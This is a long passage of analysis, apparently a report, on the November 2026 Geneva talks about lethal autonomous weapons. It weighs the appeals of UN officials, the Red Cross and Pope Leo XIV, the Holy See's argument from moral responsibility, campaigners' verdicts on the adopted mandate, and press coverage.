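The Council's membership also limited O'Flaherty's influence on the talks. Its 46 member governments were divided in Geneva, with Austria, Belgium and Ireland among the most ambitious and Britain and Turkey reportedly against binding rules. He might have persuaded some of them. But the United States, which is only an observer at the Council, and Russia, which has left it, could each have blocked a treaty mandate even if all 46 members had backed it.

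### Türk's two prohibitions

Türk's office covers every UN member, including Russia and the United States, but he, like O'Flaherty, has no power to bind them. He had raised the subject repeatedly during 2026. On 15 June he urged countries to regulate autonomous weapons and told the UN Human Rights Council that "this reality is now upon us", according to BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026).

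In September he told the Council that the reports about Zaporizhzhia had "horrified" him. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports that he joined calls for an urgent ban on "weapons that can take lives without human involvement". Taken literally, that would cover almost any autonomous weapon that can kill.

In his more careful appeal of 13 November, he called for binding rules to regulate autonomous weapons, including two specific prohibitions. This is the same two-tier approach the campaigners take. The prohibitions appear in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026), a report by the UN's news service.

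Türk wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, "either by design or in practice". If the ban covered only weapons designed to target people, a manufacturer could program a drone to recognise cars and sell it to an army that wanted to kill the drivers. Türk's ban would cover such use. But a weapon that attacks a tank will usually kill the crew, and it is unclear whether such a weapon targets people "in practice". If it does, the ban would cover many weapons that the campaigners are content to regulate rather than ban. Negotiators would have to settle this, since a state that relies on anti-tank weapons would be unlikely to accept the broader reading.

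He also wanted to ban weapons whose workings and effects their users cannot understand, predict, explain and control. Reports differ on how much understanding he would require. The UN's news service reported that he referred to weapons that users could not "fully" understand, while Edwards wrote "adequately". Probably nobody, including the developers, fully understands a modern image-recognition system, so requiring full understanding would rule out most weapons that use one to select targets. Requiring adequate understanding could still allow a weapon that its users had tested thoroughly in the conditions where they meant to use it.

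Neither prohibition was in the experts' September text. Like Human Rights Watch, Türk was asking for a treaty that contained much more than governments had agreed so far.

His reasons were also close to the campaigners'. He argued that machines do not understand the value of human life and cannot assess context or make the complex judgements that international law requires.

The officials and the campaigners had been working together, so the overlap is unsurprising. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) describes a forum in New York on 23 September at which Türk spoke. His office co-sponsored the forum with the Red Cross, six governments, a group of former leaders called The Elders, and the institute, which campaigns for a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the audience that the experts'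 September text "is not the ceiling, it is the floor".

Türk and Spoljaric's support for a treaty still carries some weight because their organisations have their own legal expertise and long experience of war, but by the autumn they were helping to run the campaign for one.

### Guterres, the Red Cross and the 2026 deadline

The 2026 deadline dates from July 2023, when Guterres asked states in his policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by then. In October 2023, he and Spoljaric asked world leaders in their *Joint call* to launch negotiations and finish them by 2026. They repeated the deadline at a UN meeting in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

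The end-of-2026 deadline was for completing a treaty, not for opening negotiations. After the November talks, states had still not agreed to start negotiating one.

In their 2023 call, Guterres and Spoljaric wanted the treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long the weapons operate, the types of target and the scale of force. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off. The experts' September text includes many of these limits, but as non-binding elements.

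In the passage that went furthest, Guterres and Spoljaric called it "unacceptably dangerous" to let machine learning control an autonomous weapon, and described such algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description is misleading, because developers usually train a model and then freeze it, so a drone's software does not rewrite itself in flight. The real problem is that a trained model can behave unexpectedly when its inputs differ from its training data, a risk that testing can reduce but not eliminate. Since most current target recognition relies on machine learning, the passage amounts to a call to ban almost any new autonomous weapon that recognises its targets.

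The appeal that Guterres and Spoljaric issued on 25 August 2026 does not repeat it, or the list of limits. They asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without specifying them, perhaps because they did not want to complicate the experts' upcoming final session. The Associated Press noted, in the report carried by PBS, that they had stopped short of calling for a blanket ban and that neither of their organisations had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons in battle.

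Guterres and Spoljaric had also changed the timetable. They had earlier called for a treaty to be finished by the deadline, but nobody could negotiate one in the four months left, so they said instead that negotiations "must begin now" and that 2026 "must mark a turning point". They set no new date for finishing. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, the UN's account of the launch, presents the appeal as a renewal of the earlier "deadline-driven push", which obscures this change.

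At the launch Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, explained why it matters that a weapon chooses its target after someone has activated it. In the meantime a soldier may surrender or be wounded, and the law would then protect him, or civilians may walk into the area. The attack could then hit someone it should not, even if the person who launched the weapon acted lawfully on what they knew. This argument is more useful than the one about software writing itself, because it applies however simple the weapon is. It also supports limits on time and area in particular, since a shorter interval leaves less opportunity for the situation to change.

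Guterres and Spoljaric called the experts' work of the previous three years "the ideal basis" for negotiations. The experts then weakened their draft before it reached the conference.

When the conference opened on 16 November, Guterres asked delegates in a video message to "move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*. This was milder than "must begin now". The adopted mandate guarantees neither a binding instrument nor the "clear prohibitions and restrictions" he had also asked for, though on a generous reading states did move towards negotiating.

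Guterres called for binding rules again at the UN Security Council on 24 November, as Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten ölümcül otonom silah sistemlerine yönelik düzenleme çağrısı* reported. The experts' report is not due until 2028, two years after his deadline for concluding a treaty. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so any pressure from the UN's top office after that will have to come from his successor.

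## What did Pope Leo XIV warn about, and what did he ask for?

On 30 October 2026, seventeen days before the Review Conference opened, Pope Leo XIV encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". In the same address, which was about AI as a whole, he warned against letting humans lose control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

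Constantin reported in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (2026) that the Pope spoke in the Apostolic Palace to people attending a meeting on the future of AI. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body, ran the meeting with the Future of Life Institute. The institute had co-sponsored September's pro-treaty forum in New York, so many of the Pope's listeners probably already agreed with him about weapons.

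Leo began by arguing that people can influence how AI develops. He said those who build, deploy and regulate it have a duty to steer it and sometimes to refuse a use altogether. In a post on X the same day, he wrote that AI's future was "not pre-determined" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also argued that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control. He was talking about AI in general, but the comparison suits weapons well. A drone that can find targets by itself after the enemy has jammed its radio link may be very useful to an army, even if nobody can predict what it will hit.

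Leo also opposed calls to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said, and he objected that the change would obscure human responsibility and leave victims to "confront a faceless entity". The governments agreed with him on this point. None of the main proposals in Geneva would have given a weapon legal standing, and the experts' September text already forbids shifting responsibility onto a machine.

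He then said that people must never hand certain decisions to machines. Constantin reports his examples as border control databases and target lists, which can reduce the people in them to data. Neither is an autonomous weapon, so a treaty on such weapons would not cover them. O'Flaherty's similar appeal two weeks later had the same gap.

The rest of the speech was about who benefits from AI and who supervises it. Leo thought the world already knew many of the ethical principles but lacked international institutions able to apply them. He wanted common standards, independent oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy for harm. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* put the demand for international rules in its headline, while ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas* (2026), a report from the Spanish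 agency EFE, led with the weapons.

None of these reports mentions a deadline or a request for a protocol. The request for "steps toward" a ban is also weaker than Stop Killer Robots' demand for a mandate to negotiate, because a government could claim to have met it by agreeing to almost any further work that might end in a ban. Even so, the November mandate is hard to describe as such a step, because negotiators deleted the words "prohibitions and restrictions" to get it adopted.

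### What "disarming" AI means

The call to disarm AI goes back to Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching, and Leo addressed this one to everybody, not only the Church's 1.4 billion members. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, and spoke at the launch on 25 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

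At the launch, the Pope said he had deliberately chosen a strong word in calling for AI to be disarmed, and compared it to nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI freed from the logics that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He added that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. Disarming AI therefore means more than taking it out of weapons, but it does not mean abolishing it. For example, software that unfairly denies poor people credit or housing could count as an instrument of exclusion.

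The nuclear comparison works better as a moral point than as a model for a treaty. A nuclear bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can count. But the Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia ran on cheap commercial minicomputers, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at the outside of a drone whether its software chooses targets.

Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) highlights the encyclical's central sentence on weapons, in which Leo ruled out leaving the choice to kill to "opaque or automated processes" and required "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The word "opaque" extends the rule to cases where an officer approves each strike but cannot see why the software recommended it.

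In October Leo asked for human "oversight" rather than "control". Oversight is arguably the weaker requirement, since someone who can only watch a weapon and abort its attack oversees it without choosing its targets. The Holy See's diplomats went back to "control" in November, so Leo's wording probably does not mean the Holy See had changed its position.

Leo had also warned at UNESCO in Paris in September that AI could become "yet another instrument of domination and injustice". He saw a paradox in a society that credits computers with intelligence while struggling to recognise human dignity. This helps explain why he insists that machines are tools, since people who think of a program as a mind may find it more natural to let it decide.

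The rule against letting machines decide to kill comes from Pope Francis. As Leo recalled in October, Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that AI was an "exciting and fearsome tool" and that nobody should ever entrust a machine with the decision to take a human life. Francis also asked them to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). That August, Holy See diplomats quoted the same speech to the experts in Geneva, including its claim that human dignity depends on keeping "a space for proper human control". Leo has given this position the authority of an encyclical and made it part of a much broader programme for AI.

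### The argument from responsibility

The Holy See has explained its reasons in Geneva over several years. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deciding to kill someone is a moral judgement, and somebody must be able to answer for it.
2. Answering for it takes a conscience and the ability to recognise the victim as a person.
3. A machine has neither.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, the machine decides that this person will die.
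5. Nobody can answer for that decision, so people may not delegate it.

The Holy See made the claim about machines most plainly in its paper for the November conference. It argued that machines can only calculate and that "moral judgement cannot be reduced to a calculation", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, told the experts in 2024 that autonomous weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities", according to WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons*. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, also bases the case on the machine's lack of a conscience. This argument does not require a belief in God, and Türk and the campaigners reason in much the same way.

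Critics' best reply to Leo draws on his own description of machines. If a weapon is only a tool, it decides nothing, and the person who used it did the killing. The commander chose the time, the area and the type of target, and remains answerable for the result, just as an artillery officer is answerable for shells that land on people he never saw. On this view, nobody has delegated a moral decision, because the weapon only sorted sensor data according to people's instructions.

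A defender of the pope's argument can accept that the commander is answerable for launching the weapon, but object that no one judged that this particular person could be killed. An officer who posts a soldier at a checkpoint does not judge each case either, but the soldier does. The soldier can refuse to fire on a child, and can stand trial for having fired. If a machine replaces the soldier, only the officer's responsibility remains.

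The commander's own responsibility may also be weaker than it looks. It is fair to blame people for what they could foresee. A court could hold a commander liable for whatever a weapon does, but if nobody expected what it did, liability would be closer to an insurance rule than to a finding of guilt. The Holy See's representative at the 2021 Review Conference argued that only humans "understand the connections between cause and effect" (Vatican News, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, 2021). But even humans can't fully understand those connections when a weapon is unpredictable.

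I find this reply convincing for weapons that hunt people and for weapons that surprise their users.

The argument is weaker for a weapon that attacks only radar dishes, in a small area, for ten minutes. The officer can foresee nearly everything that matters in that case, so a human operator would have little left to judge. The argument therefore supports a ban on some autonomous weapons better than a ban on all.

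Another objection is that human soldiers have consciences and have still committed atrocities throughout history. If machines killed fewer civilians, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths. Under the argument from responsibility, the killing is wrong even when the machine picks the right target, so the argument offers no rebuttal based on outcomes. Catholics disagree about military AI. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, described the conflict between faith and profession as "a moral and spiritual battlefield".

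A government can accept the Holy See's case on autonomous weapons and still keep an army. During the week of the conference, Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Sofia that Leo considers just war theory, the Church's traditional test of when fighting is permissible, outdated. But as InfoVaticana pointed out, the Holy See kept that dispute out of its conference paper and did not question armed self-defence.

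### The Holy See's part in the conference

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, conducts the pope's diplomacy and has been a party to the CCW since 1997. Balestrero's title, Permanent Observer, refers only to the Holy See's standing at the UN, where it has no vote, so it could not vote on the First Committee's resolution in October. In Geneva, however, its consent counted as much as Russia's, and the exclusion of observers from the closed talks did not apply to it.

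That gave the Holy See a veto but no way to force a ban through. The adopted mandate contains neither a ban nor a moratorium, but the Holy See did not block it, presumably because it preferred a weak mandate to none.

The Holy See's position paper is dated 19 November, the Thursday of the conference, when delegates were already arguing over individual words. It asked for a legally binding agreement and a moratorium until states had one. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the wording, which covers both the "development and use" of these weapons.

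The paper also makes arguments that don't depend on whether a machine can be responsible. The Holy See warned that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". For example, even if two automated defence systems worked as designed, each might classify the other's response as an attack and keep firing before any officer understood what had happened. The Holy See also argued that AI distances decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts", and that rebuilding after a war depends partly on how the two sides fought it.

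The paper revived a 2021 proposal for an international organisation to supervise the development of AI. The proposal fits Leo's call for institutions, but it goes far beyond what a conference on particular conventional weapons could set up.

The Holy See had made most of these requests before. In 2018 its representative told CCW members that it was time to keep autonomous weapons from becoming "the reality of tomorrow's warfare", according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). In 2024 the Holy See backed Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026.

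### A ban or two tiers?

Taken literally, Leo's October request goes further than the campaigners' two-tier approach. A ban on all lethal autonomous weapons would leave few autonomous weapons to regulate. It would cover even a drone that searches for tanks along a small stretch of the front, no matter how tightly its operators had limited it.

The Holy See's position paper is closer to what the campaigners want. According to InfoVaticana, it proposed a binding instrument that would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Like the campaigners, the Holy See would prohibit weapons that target human beings. It would also prohibit weapons "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted by Catholic Culture, whereas the campaigners' other test is how much control people have over the weapon.

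That test is much stricter than humanitarian law, which allows an attack that will probably kill some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording would remove that allowance for autonomous weapons, so an army could hardly use one near a town. The wording also refers to "human" casualties, not civilian ones, and it is unclear whether a tank's crew would count as accidental casualties. Türk's proposal to ban weapons that target people "in practice" raises the same difficulty. If tank crews do count, the weapons left to regulate would mostly be those that shoot down missiles and drones away from people. Although the paper has two tiers, its effect could come close to the general ban that Leo asked for.

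### Leo's remarks after the conference

Leo spoke about war again at his weekly audience in St Peter's Square on 25 November, the Wednesday after the conference. Ibrahim (2026) summarised his remarks for Syria's state news agency in *Pope Leo XIV urges end to arms race*, drawing on a Vatican News report. Leo asked those in power to end the arms race and recognise how much civilians suffer, especially children and families. He also described the growing role of machines in strategic decisions and new forms of hybrid warfare, including cyberattacks and the manipulation of information.

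The summary contains no comment on the Geneva talks, so Leo's remarks are not a verdict on their outcome. Most of what he described, such as cyberattacks and machines that advise on strategy, is also outside the expert group's mandate. But he observed that technologies developed for defence can quickly become offensive. This matters for a future treaty because missile defences are among the autonomous weapons that the campaigners would regulate rather than ban.

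## How did campaigners judge the outcome?

On the morning the conference closed, the coalition Stop Killer Robots said states had adopted a "watered-down mandate" that "fails to chart a clear path" to a binding instrument. Nicole van Rooijen, its executive director, said that putting off binding rules "puts civilians and humanity at risk" because armed forces were already deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". The news agency AFP quoted both statements in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

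The coalition's criticism sounds harsher in other versions. Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026), the French text of the AFP report, paraphrases the coalition as saying that the mandate "does not really open the way" to a binding instrument. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) has a similar paraphrase. The direct English quotation is probably the original, and it is easier to defend. The mandate does leave a way to a treaty because the experts may recommend a protocol, but that way is hardly clear when any one government can stop them.

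Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, called the result "disappointing". She told AFP that it lacked "the urgent action needed to agree new rules" while "the technology is racing ahead". This was milder than the organisation's language before the conference. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the November meeting "a decisive moment" for starting negotiations. Four days before the conference opened, the organisation warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

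Coyle's complaint about urgency is hard to dispute, because the mandate sets a date for a report but none for agreeing on rules, and the experts do not meet until March 2027.

These two verdicts come from one coalition, which Human Rights Watch helps to run, so Coyle's agreement with van Rooijen adds little independent evidence. The coalition, Stop Killer Robots, was also likely to criticise almost any result short of negotiations. In August it had told governments that "nothing less" would be acceptable in 2026. Amnesty International's *Geneva* records that it also condemned the previous Review Conference, in 2021, for lack of progress. The campaign did, however, judge the 2026 result by a standard it had announced beforehand.

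### Is the mandate "watered down"?

Whether the phrase is fair depends on which text the mandate is compared with. Stop Killer Robots is right if the comparison is with Schialer's draft, because treaty supporters lost the protocol, the word "negotiate" and a third of the meeting time between that draft and the adopted text. The mandate is even weaker compared with the seven-state proposal.

The United States also made a concession, since it did not get a non-binding result fixed in advance or a timetable running to 2031. But supporters of a treaty gave up more, because they lost the one commitment they had come for. Leaving open whether the result will be binding does the United States little harm as long as it can refuse consent to a protocol later.

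The mandate looks better than the one it replaces, though much of it is old. The consensus requirement and the open legal form both come from the 2023 text, which a Dutch disarmament ambassador called a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech published by Netherlands and You as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Under that text, the experts also had to take account of "the example of existing Protocols", so a protocol was already a possibility, though the wording was weaker.

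The new mandate requires the experts to draft an instrument instead of its elements, and to address in their report whether states should adopt it as a protocol. The second change is probably more useful to campaigners, because under the old mandate opponents of a treaty could discuss its content for years without taking a formal position on its legal form. In 2028 they will have to agree to a protocol, refuse one, or find another way to postpone the question.

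So states left Geneva with at least as much as they had when they arrived. "Watered-down" accurately describes what happened to the proposals that week, but it would be misleading about the whole process since 2023. "Nothing burger", a phrase NPR quoted from an unnamed campaigner, goes too far.

### Who blocked a stronger mandate?

Stop Killer Robots does not name any country in the AFP report. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, wrote that activists accused "military powers like Russia and the United States" of blocking stronger language, and that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, had also said on the last scheduled day of talks that "a minority of states continue to block progress", according to Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, a comparison of news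 coverage.

The case against Russia is strong for the final hours, when the wording it reportedly objected to was removed from the text. That account comes from Løvold, whose employer, Lex International, criticised the result, but what journalists saw is consistent with it. Le Quotidien reported that delegates gathered around their Russian counterpart for much of a break before midnight that was meant to be short. Fifteen representatives later went to a staircase to talk quietly. Julien Thöni, the conference president, confirmed that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and then settled for "elaborate".

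Diplomats made similar complaints. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an early version of a Reuters report, cites one who said military powers had managed to impose many obstacles.

It is less clear who was responsible for the loss of "protocol", which mattered more. The United States is an obvious candidate, since its own proposal ruled out a binding text. But Britain, France and Germany had also proposed negotiations that left open whether the instrument would be binding, according to Semblen's summary of the Reuters coverage. States finally adopted the word "instrument" and left its nature undecided, which is close to what those three governments had asked for. Their plan would have kept the word "negotiate", so Russia's objections still made the result weaker than the European compromise. Even so, campaigners who blame only Russia and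 the United States give too little weight to the European governments' role.

The consensus rule makes it difficult to work out which governments were responsible for the outcome. Once one government says it will refuse a protocol, others that dislike the idea can keep quiet and let that government take the blame. EU diplomats named five governments besides Russia and the United States as resisting binding rules, but the public record doesn't show how many of them would have objected if Russia had not.

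### Would a faster treaty have protected civilians?

Van Rooijen's argument has two parts: the weapons are already in use, and delaying a treaty therefore puts people at risk.

Her first claim covers more than autonomous weapons, since "AI in the targeting cycle" would include decision support software, which the proposed treaty would not regulate. Much of the harm that drones now cause should not be attributed to autonomous weapons either. NPR cites UN figures showing that drones have caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but it describes the drones killing civilians there and in Ukraine and Gaza as "semi-autonomous", with people still controlling them remotely. The Associated Press reported that activists know of some strikes by drones acting independently, and that armies have not yet deployed such drones widely.

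The dates also weaken the claim that the November decision endangers civilians now. The seven-state plan, the fastest proposed, would have delivered a draft protocol in November 2027. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. The protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war each took almost three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in late 2027 would have taken effect in about 2030. Any protocol produced under Schialer's version or the adopted mandate would take effect a year later.

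If the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, the November decision will have caused a year's delay compared with the seven-state plan and none compared with Schialer's. The greater danger for the campaigners is that no protocol follows at all. Van Rooijen's word "delaying" understates that danger, because it implies that a treaty is coming.

A treaty would also bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out. A treaty might still influence them, for instance if their allies refused to host or buy banned weapons, but only slowly and uncertainly. The unnamed campaigner who told NPR "I am concerned people will die because of this" may turn out to be right, but showing it would require identifying an army that would have held back under a treaty and did not without one.

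Hehir gave a more practical reason to act quickly. "We're likely to see the systems proliferate," she told NPR after the deal. She argued that some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are "easy to purchase or even to create", so individuals and criminal groups could get them as well as armies could. The inexpensive minicomputers in the drones from Zaporizhzhia support her point.

Her argument is strongest as a case for acting before the weapons become common, because governments that have not yet bought many of them, or built their tactics around them, give up less by accepting limits. It is weaker as a case for what a treaty could achieve against private users. A protocol could oblige governments to control exports and criminalise private possession, but the computers these weapons use also run delivery robots and factory cameras. If a competent hobbyist can assemble such a weapon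 from ordinary parts, a ban will restrain defence ministries much more than gangs.

### "Two more years"

Other treaty advocates focused on how long the talks have already lasted. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", ABC News reported. A frustrated delegate had used nearly the same image earlier in the week. In NPR's account, that remark follows the American proposal for five more years of work, a much longer extension than the one adopted.

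Fihn's prediction is reasonable. The mandate does more than continue the talks, since it requires a document and a recommendation by 2028. But the states whose objections shaped it in November can object again in 2028, and the text doesn't prevent the parties from giving the experts another two years after that. She would be wrong if either Russia or the United States changed its position enough to allow a protocol, but neither government has given any sign of doing so.

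Max Tegmark, a machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, was more critical. He said states "have agreed it is sufficient to just talk" for a 14th year while these weapons "enable atrocities".

The count is fair, and it varies between 12, 13 and 14 years among campaigners because CCW members decided in November 2013 to take up the subject and first met on it in May 2014. The word "sufficient" is unfair, because about a hundred governments openly wanted a binding treaty and accepted the mandate for fear of getting nothing.

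A better version of Tegmark's complaint is that the consensus rule gave the treaty's supporters a veto too. Austria or Mexico could have refused the 4:30 text and let the expert group's mandate lapse, leaving Russia and the United States to explain why the talks had ended. The supporters decided it was better to keep a weak process. Whether they were right depends largely on whether they could have negotiated elsewhere, as some observers and former officers were already urging them to do.

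Tegmark also gave too little support for the word "atrocities". The Zaporizhzhia strike remains the best-documented case, and the evidence of larger-scale killing mostly concerns drones that people fly and software that recommends targets.

On 22 November, Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that records civilian harm from explosive weapons, published *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026), which concluded that governments had "failed to agree binding rules" after 13 years of UN talks. That is true, but the title makes a broader claim, since most of what people mean by AI warfare was outside the conference's remit.

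Fihn, Tegmark and Hehir spoke for organisations that had worked for the same treaty as Stop Killer Robots. Their verdicts show that treaty advocates agreed about the result, but the verdicts would be more persuasive if any of these organisations had been undecided beforehand.

### The Red Cross's regret

The International Committee of the Red Cross is a humanitarian body, not a campaign group. States gave it a formal role in the Geneva Conventions, and it needs the trust of all sides to reach prisoners and the wounded, so it has reason to choose its words carefully when it criticises governments.

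The Red Cross's response was correspondingly narrow. It regretted, according to Semblen's summary of press reports, that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate, and it repeated its appeal for a binding treaty. The first statement precisely describes what the mandate lacks. Neither NPR nor Semblen reports that the Red Cross accused any country.

"Regret" was a restrained word for the Red Cross to choose, because by its own standards the conference failed on the form, timing and content of the rules. Before the talks it had called for binding rules within a year, and on the third day it warned in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) that states "must act now". The adopted mandate also mentions neither of the two bans the Red Cross wants.

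Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told NPR that the underlying objection was a "fundamental ethical concern" about an algorithm determining who lives and who dies, and that this was "not something that you can fix with better technology". If she is right, two more years of technical improvement will not make a ban less necessary. But her argument will not persuade a government that does not share its moral premise, and such a government has no reason to address it under the mandate, which directs the experts to existing humanitarian law.

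Hinds also said that the commander "remains accountable" for an unlawful attack, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. American diplomats could make the same point to defend existing law. Her remark usefully corrects the sweeping claim that autonomous weapons leave no one responsible. It suggests that the Red Cross's case for new rules rests on the ethical objection and the need for specific limits, more than on a complete absence of accountability today.

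### The case for calling it progress

Thöni presented the result to reporters as proof that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results", according to Reuters in *Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more guarded. She acknowledged that people could view the result positively or negatively, given that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year.

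Reports differ on whether Thöni or Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement". Reuters and the outlets that Semblen compares attribute the phrase to Thöni, while the Associated Press attributes it to Nakamitsu. The outlets that name Thöni may not be independent of one another, since newspapers often reprint the same agency copy. Both officials defended the deal that morning, so probably both used the phrase, perhaps one repeating the other. Only Nakamitsu is reported to have qualified it so openly.

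Both had reasons to present the outcome favourably. Thöni had presided over a conference that never adopted an agenda, and ending on Saturday morning without a deal would have been a failure for him as well as for the treaty. Nakamitsu works for Guterres, and she must continue to deal with the governments that had just missed his deadline.

Whether Thöni's claim holds depends on what counts as a "concrete result". The conference produced instructions for further work, with dates and a budget, but did not limit the use of any weapon. That is still more than many delegates expected after Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". This is perhaps the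 most useful verdict, because the diplomat wanted what the campaigners wanted and had seen the alternatives fail.

Nakamitsu said that the path to a legally binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed", as Semblen quotes her. She is right about the text of the November mandate, since it allows the experts to recommend a protocol. But the 2023 mandate also left that path open, so the conference did not open it. In September she had described the experts' text as a floor on which states should build. The November mandate gives states time to do so, but it adds no prohibition to the experts' text, and negotiators removed an instruction to write one.

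Thöni described the coming work more ambitiously than the mandate does. He told AFP it should establish "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate instead. That sounds like the campaigners' two-tier approach, but the mandate covers only applying existing law, and codifying or developing it if the experts see a need. It does not mention prohibitions. His phrase "according to international humanitarian law" could also limit the first group to weapons that are already unlawful. A ban on targeting people, which both the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want, would go further. Supporters of a treaty can quote the president's interpretation when the experts meet in March, but Russia does not have to accept it.

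## How did the press judge the talks?

On the weekend of 21 and 22 November, one headline described the talks' decision as countries opening a path towards a pact on killer robots, while another described the same decision as the talks collapsing. Perhaps the harshest verdict came a day later from Pierre Haski, a columnist for the French public radio station France Inter. In *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l'umanità* ("Not banning autonomous weapons is a failure for humanity"), he called the result a failure of humanity (Haski, 2026).

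### Haski's column in Internazionale

The Italian magazine Internazionale published the column on 23 November, in a translation by Andrea Sparacino. It is one French commentator's opinion, not the magazine's. Two days earlier, Internazionale's website had carried the same Reuters report as Geo News, under the neutral headline "States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028". On 24 November it ran another article, which an Italian news aggregator listed as Zazoom's *Le armi autonome e il limite della diplomazia* (2026) ("Autonomous weapons and the limit of diplomacy"). According to the aggregator's summary, the conference "should have" given the experts a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. This wording makes one of several competing proposals sound like the conference's agreed task.

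Haski argued that if the world were a democracy, it would have banned these weapons. He said the United States, Russia and Israel had prevented a ban that more than a hundred countries wanted. He wrote that all three are fighting wars in which armies already use AI. He thought China was just as reluctant to accept limits, but wanted to look like the leader of the global south and could leave the vetoes to Moscow and Washington. In his view, the outcome reflected a return to force in international relations at the expense of law.

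He offered little evidence about the conference itself. He linked to an Al Jazeera report and quoted, without comment, a Stop Killer Robots press release complaining that the conference had excluded everyone who opposes automated killing. That is an exaggeration. The closed talks shut out campaigners and the Red Cross, but Austria, Mexico, the Holy See and dozens of other treaty supporters were entitled to attend.

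Most of his other evidence is historical. He counted the bans on poison gas and landmines as successes, and the return of cluster munitions in Ukraine as a setback. He also quoted a passage from *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, in which the head of the Pentagon's research agency opposes a type of weapon but would want it if America's adversaries had it. In the Italian text, the weapons are "atomic", which is probably a slip for "autonomous", since the United States has had atomic bombs since 1945.

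The remark about democracy is only partly right. October's lopsided vote in the First Committee suggests that a majority in Geneva would have opened negotiations. But none of the main proposals would have banned anything in November. A majority also cannot impose a treaty on the countries it outvotes, as Haski's own example shows. Neither Russia nor Ukraine ever joined the convention that bans cluster munitions.

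His list of three opponents is probably also too short, since the EU diplomats who spoke to Politico named four more. His explanation of China's behaviour is a guess about motives, although China's abstention in October is consistent with it.

### What the headlines imply

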